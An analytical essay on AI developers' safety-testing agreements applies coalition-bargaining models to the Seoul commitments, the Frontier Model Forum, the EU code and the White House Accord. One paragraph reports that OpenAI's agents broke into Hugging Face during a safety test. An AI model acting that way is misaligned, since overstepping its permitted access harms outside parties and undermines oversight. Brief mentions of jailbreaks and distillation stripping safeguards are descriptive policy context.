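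Most countries free-ride when contracts are complete. When contracts are incomplete, a country that invests in clean technology can expect the others to demand larger emissions cuts from it at the next negotiation. The fear of losing the benefit of its investment discourages it from investing, which is known as a hold-up problem. A long agreement encourages investment by postponing the next negotiation. Battaglini and Harstad show that only large coalitions commit to long agreements, so a country that stays out leaves the others with a short agreement and little investment, which harms the country itself.

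Testing tools could have the same role as clean technology. A developer with excellent tools might have to do more testing under the next pact, so it would build fewer tools if that pact was only a year away. Suppose that if the sixth developer stayed out, the other five would sign for one year and, with poor tools, test at level 3 instead of 5. The sixth developer would then get 15.5 by staying out, instead of 25.5. It would get 18 by signing, so it signs.

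The five also have a reason to choose the short pact. They would get 11.5 each this year instead of 13.5, but 18 a year afterwards if the sixth then joined. The short pact is worthwhile for them if they value next year's payoff at more than about 31% of this year's. This argument depends on the short pact being weak, whereas under the one-year pact considered earlier the five still tested at level 5.

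That may not be true of AI. If developers can buy or build good testing tools within months, they have little to fear from the next negotiation, and the reason to join disappears. To keep a long pact's tests from becoming outdated, its designers could fix the membership for several years and let an outside body update the tests. But a developer would then have to sign without knowing how expensive the tests might become.

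### Matching terms to obstacles

In the table, delay means the sales and market position that a developer loses by releasing its product later.

| Term | Main obstacle | What changes for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum participation | Free riding | Refusing to sign leaves it with no pact to benefit from |
| Member-only benefits | Free riding | Staying out means losing something it wants |
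| Deposits | Distrust | It knows that a rival that breaks the pact will lose money |
| Side payments | Unequal stakes | Developers with more to gain cover part of its costs |
| Windfall clause | Delay | Coming second costs it less |
| Required insurance | Free riding | It cannot stay out, and testing lowers its premium |
| Matchmaker | Distrust | A third party arranges and checks its deals with rivals |
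| Contract length | Free riding | Staying out leaves the others with a short, weak pact |

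## Comparing the predictions with pacts developers have signed

AI developers have made several safety agreements since 2024. None is a binding testing pact in the full sense, but the five in the table allow a rough test of the predictions.

| Agreement | Who signed | Notable absences | Testing required | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including one from China | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Each company checks its models against limits it sets itself | None |
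| Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | All members of the forum | xAI, Chinese developers | None | No published penalty |
| OpenAI–Anthropic joint evaluation, 2025 | The two companies | Everyone else | One round of tests on released models | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | 21 companies in full, xAI in part | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Managing severe risks from the most advanced models | The EU's AI Act, which applies to non-signatories too |
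| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft, Chinese developers | Internal monitoring, which an outside auditor checks | None |

### A pledge with self-chosen limits

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The first 16 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page on the commitments (2024).

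Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the framework had to state the point at which a risk from the company's models would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that point.

A promise to halt is the most burdensome clause a pact can contain, yet 16 companies accepted this one, probably because each company sets its own limits. In the running example, this is like six developers signing a pact to test at whatever level each prefers. They would all choose level 1, as they would without a pact. Signatories may also change their approach later, as long as they explain the change publicly.

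The Seoul commitments therefore fit Barrett's conclusion that an agreement can attract many members if it requires little beyond what they would do anyway. They may still have had some effect, since a company that has to publish its limits can be criticized if they are lax. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, but this count is not a compliance rate, because some signatories may have published earlier and some of the twelve may never have signed.

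### Sharing information and testing a rival's models

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by the AI industry. Its executive director told Congress in June 2026 that its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had all signed its information-sharing agreement (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. One such weakness is a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Only members receive the information, and sharing is voluntary.

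The forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had exchanged jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, among other things, and that it had used the agreement to develop datasets for evaluating models. But the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the forum would enforce it, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

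This arrangement resembles the earlier case in which members share test results only with each other. Full participation matches the model's prediction, but it is weak evidence for the model because a company can sign and then share very little.

As in that case, members have a reason to share with outsiders. The forum plans to try this, starting with other frontier developers. If it does, a developer such as xAI will have less reason to join.

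OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to a testing pact when they tested each other's models. Theory predicts that two developers will cooperate whenever both gain, and these two cooperated. But they tested only models already on the market, so the results could not delay a launch. Neither company had to repeat the tests.

Elon Musk proposed a more demanding version in September 2026, in which competing labs would test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A developer would have to show rivals an unreleased model and might have to delay its release because of what they found. If several developers agreed to this, their decisions would be much stronger evidence about the theory than the 2025 exercise is.

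### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The code of practice is one way for a company to show that it meets those duties. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with severe risks, and it is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* explains that these companies must keep a safety framework up to date, identify the large-scale risks their models pose, and work out how those risks could arise.

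*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

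A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the company must report its own safety measures and explain how they meet the Act's requirements. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. When a company has signed, the Commission focuses on whether it follows the code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories can also expect smaller fines.

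Meta's position therefore differs from that of the sixth developer in the running example. Suppose a law holds all six developers to level 3, and each gets 13.5 whether or not it signs a code. A developer will sign if doing so saves it 0.5 in paperwork, but will refuse if the code also contains copyright rules that would lower its payoff by 1. It tests at level 3 in either case, so its refusal does not reduce anyone's safety. This assumes that the regulator holds non-signatories to the same level, which may be difficult if it knows less about what they do.

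Required insurance is the closest case among the earlier models, since a developer cannot escape it by refusing to join. The Commission lets signatories withdraw at any time. In an ordinary pact this would encourage free-riding, but here a company that withdrew would lose the benefits of signing while still having the legal duties.

xAI's choice does not fit any of the models, because they all treat a pact as a single package. Its partial signature suggests that the safety chapter was not what put it off. An analyst who saw only that xAI had not signed the whole code could easily have concluded the opposite.

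Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules faced their first test in October, over incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Most companies decided whether to sign a year before anyone could be fined, when they could only guess how strict the regulator would be.

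### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 has four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine describes:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This includes risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
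3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three layers.

The accord contains no common test and no level that a model must reach, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. In December, they set dates for the first steps, which Stan lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a meeting of the board committee.

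Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord therefore depends on how the signatories respond to one another's breaches. The regular meetings and outside auditors could make those breaches easier to notice.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord and sent it to the others before a lunch at the White House, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The process was a little like Bloch's bargaining game, except that Zuckerberg also chose the terms, which are fixed in that game.

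That may be why the company that rejected the EU's code could lead this agreement. Zuckerberg and Huang had earlier opposed a White House plan for a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and the plan stalled, according to Li Jia's Wallstreetcn article (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. Developers might accept a mild pledge to avoid a stricter rule, as firms do in McEvoy and Stranlund's model of voluntary agreements with industries. The threat of such a rule was not very strong, since Trump opposed federal AI legislation, but Congress or the states could still act, and companies may have wanted to be ready.

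Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. AMD and Palantir also attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Free riding is a poor explanation for Microsoft and Amazon, because the accord would have placed little burden on them and both had already signed the EU's code, which has legal force behind it.

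The events before the accord support one assumption of the running example, that an accident at one developer harms the others. During a safety test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the break-in, but the pressure for new controls fell on the whole industry, and uninvolved companies also signed the accord. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, so OpenAI's accident was not the only source of that pressure.

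### Testing three predictions

The table shows how the main American developers and Zhipu.ai responded to the four agreements that had more than two signatories.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Forum's agreement | EU code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | – |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
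| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | – |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | – | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Zhipu.ai | Signed | – | – | – |

Pledges should attract more signatories than binding duties because breaking them has few consequences. Some of the evidence fits this prediction. Of the first 16 companies to sign in Seoul, only eight signed the EU's code in full, and xAI signed one chapter. The seven that did not sign were G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. However, some of them may have had little reason to sign if they offered no general-purpose model in the EU.

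The totals go against the prediction, with 21 full signatures for the code and 16 original ones for Seoul. But many of the 21 are smaller companies that took on no testing duties by signing, because the safety chapter does not apply to them. The accord is a more serious problem for the prediction. It is a pledge with no penalty, yet only five of the seven American developers in the table signed it. Five also signed the EU's code in full, and a sixth signed its safety chapter. Developers evidently consider more than whether an agreement is binding, and they may care more about who organises it and what else it contains.

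None of the five agreements really tests the prediction that demanding pacts stay small, because none sets a common standard that some models might fail and delays the release of those that do. The Seoul commitments have a halt clause but no common limit, and the accord has auditors but no agreed standard for them to apply. The joint evaluation had the fewest participants, but it was not demanding, and the two companies arranged it between themselves, so its small size does not show that strict terms kept others away.

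Most of the large American developers have signed the EU's code, which comes closest to a demanding agreement. This is not evidence against open-membership models, which predict only two or three signatories for a costly pact among equals. Those models assume that a developer can avoid the cost by staying out, and the AI Act removes that option.

At least one capable developer has stayed out of each agreement, which fits the third prediction. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because there are enough capable developers that almost any list will omit one, whatever their reasons. The theory's stronger claim is that an outsider stays out because the others will keep testing without it, and that it then tests less than they do. Neither Meta's refusal in Europe nor Microsoft's and Amazon's absence in Washington shows this.

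The developers that stay out also change from one agreement to the next. Meta refused to sign the EU's code but drafted the accord, while Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the accord. If differences in stakes explained who stays out, the developers with the least to lose from an accident should be missing each time. The pattern fits better with companies judging each set of terms, and perhaps each organiser, separately. This is a reason not to assume that the same developer will always hold out.

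### Chinese developers and the US–China divide

No major Chinese developer has signed the EU's code or the White House Accord, and none belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. However, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai did sign at the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea convened. The accord, by contrast, came from a meeting between an American president and American executives, several of whom spoke of winning or leading in AI. If a Chinese company never had a realistic chance to sign, its absence doesn't show whether it would.

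Chinese outsiders may also benefit less from a pact than the running example suggests. Meserole told Congress that some foreign developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. The copied model gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards. If so, a pact's testing would do little to make an outsider's models safer, and the outsider's accidents could still harm the signatories. A wider pact would then be worth more to existing members, and an outsider would gain less by free riding.

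A simulation gives some further evidence on the divide. In *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), language models played companies, governments and other organisations affected by AI policy. Each model received a dated record of its organisation's past actions, along with evidence the others could not see. It could then propose joint action to a partner by saying what it offered, what it needed in return and why the two would do better together.

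In a setting with 13 such actors, the models formed 77 coalitions, none of which included actors from both the United States and China. When Le and colleagues instructed the models to seek coalitions across this divide, 37 of 72 included actors from both countries. They attribute the difference to the instruction and describe the divide as a strong default rather than a constraint, meaning that the models could find joint proposals acceptable to both sides but did not look for them unprompted.

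The result may not carry over to a testing pact. The paper's case study with 13 actors concerns the American export controls of 2022, which stopped China from buying advanced AI chips. That subject is especially unlikely to bring the two sides together. Language models may also reproduce the rivalry in their training data instead of reflecting what each side would gain. About half of the coalitions still included actors from only one side after the instruction, so even a deliberate effort to unite the two sides might often fail.

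In another of the paper's examples, the simulated Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other to support an American programme that gives researchers computing power. Both companies did contribute, Nvidia with $30 million and Microsoft with $20 million. But they made separate commitments to the government programme, as four other firms did, and had no agreement with each other. The simulation was right about two of the contributors but wrong to attribute their support to a deal between companies rather than to the government's work.

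### Why the evidence is weak

The bargaining models could lead to the same mistake. Governments organised three of the five agreements, so a company's signature may reflect its relations with a government more than its expectations about rivals. The American government accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Before the accord, according to Li Jia, the White House had told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more. Executives who then signed in front of the president may have wanted goodwill, which none of the payoffs include. That pressure had limits, since two of the largest companies at the lunch did not sign.

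Legislation could make voluntary signatures even harder to interpret. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. If one passed, it would determine which developers have to test in the United States without showing which of them would have signed a pact.

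Five agreements are also a small sample, and they are not independent. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all five, and Google in four, so a change in one company's leadership or legal advice could alter several entries in the table. With so few cases, an analyst can nearly always find a difference between two agreements that could explain why one had more signatories.

Many of the accord's terms match what developers already do, so signing it is weak evidence of how much testing they would accept. Most of the large developers had safety teams and frameworks before they signed. According to Fladgate, OpenAI had just cancelled the release of its latest model because of safety concerns, though no pact required it to. Anthropic is paying for far more than the single auditor the accord calls for. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years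 on evaluation, including evaluators who work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees (RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026)). To measure an agreement's effect, an analyst would need to know what each company had planned to do without it.

Public evidence on compliance is scarce, and some of it is discouraging. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet provided access by late April 2024. This fits the prediction that developers neglect a pledge when breaking it has no consequences for them. But the report covers only the first few months, and practical or legal difficulties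 could also have caused the delay.

The accord's deadlines will make some breaches easier to see, such as a company's failure to have an auditor by 31 December. It is much harder to observe whether the accord makes companies test more thoroughly. That would require the auditors to publish what they found and the companies to reveal how they tested before they signed.
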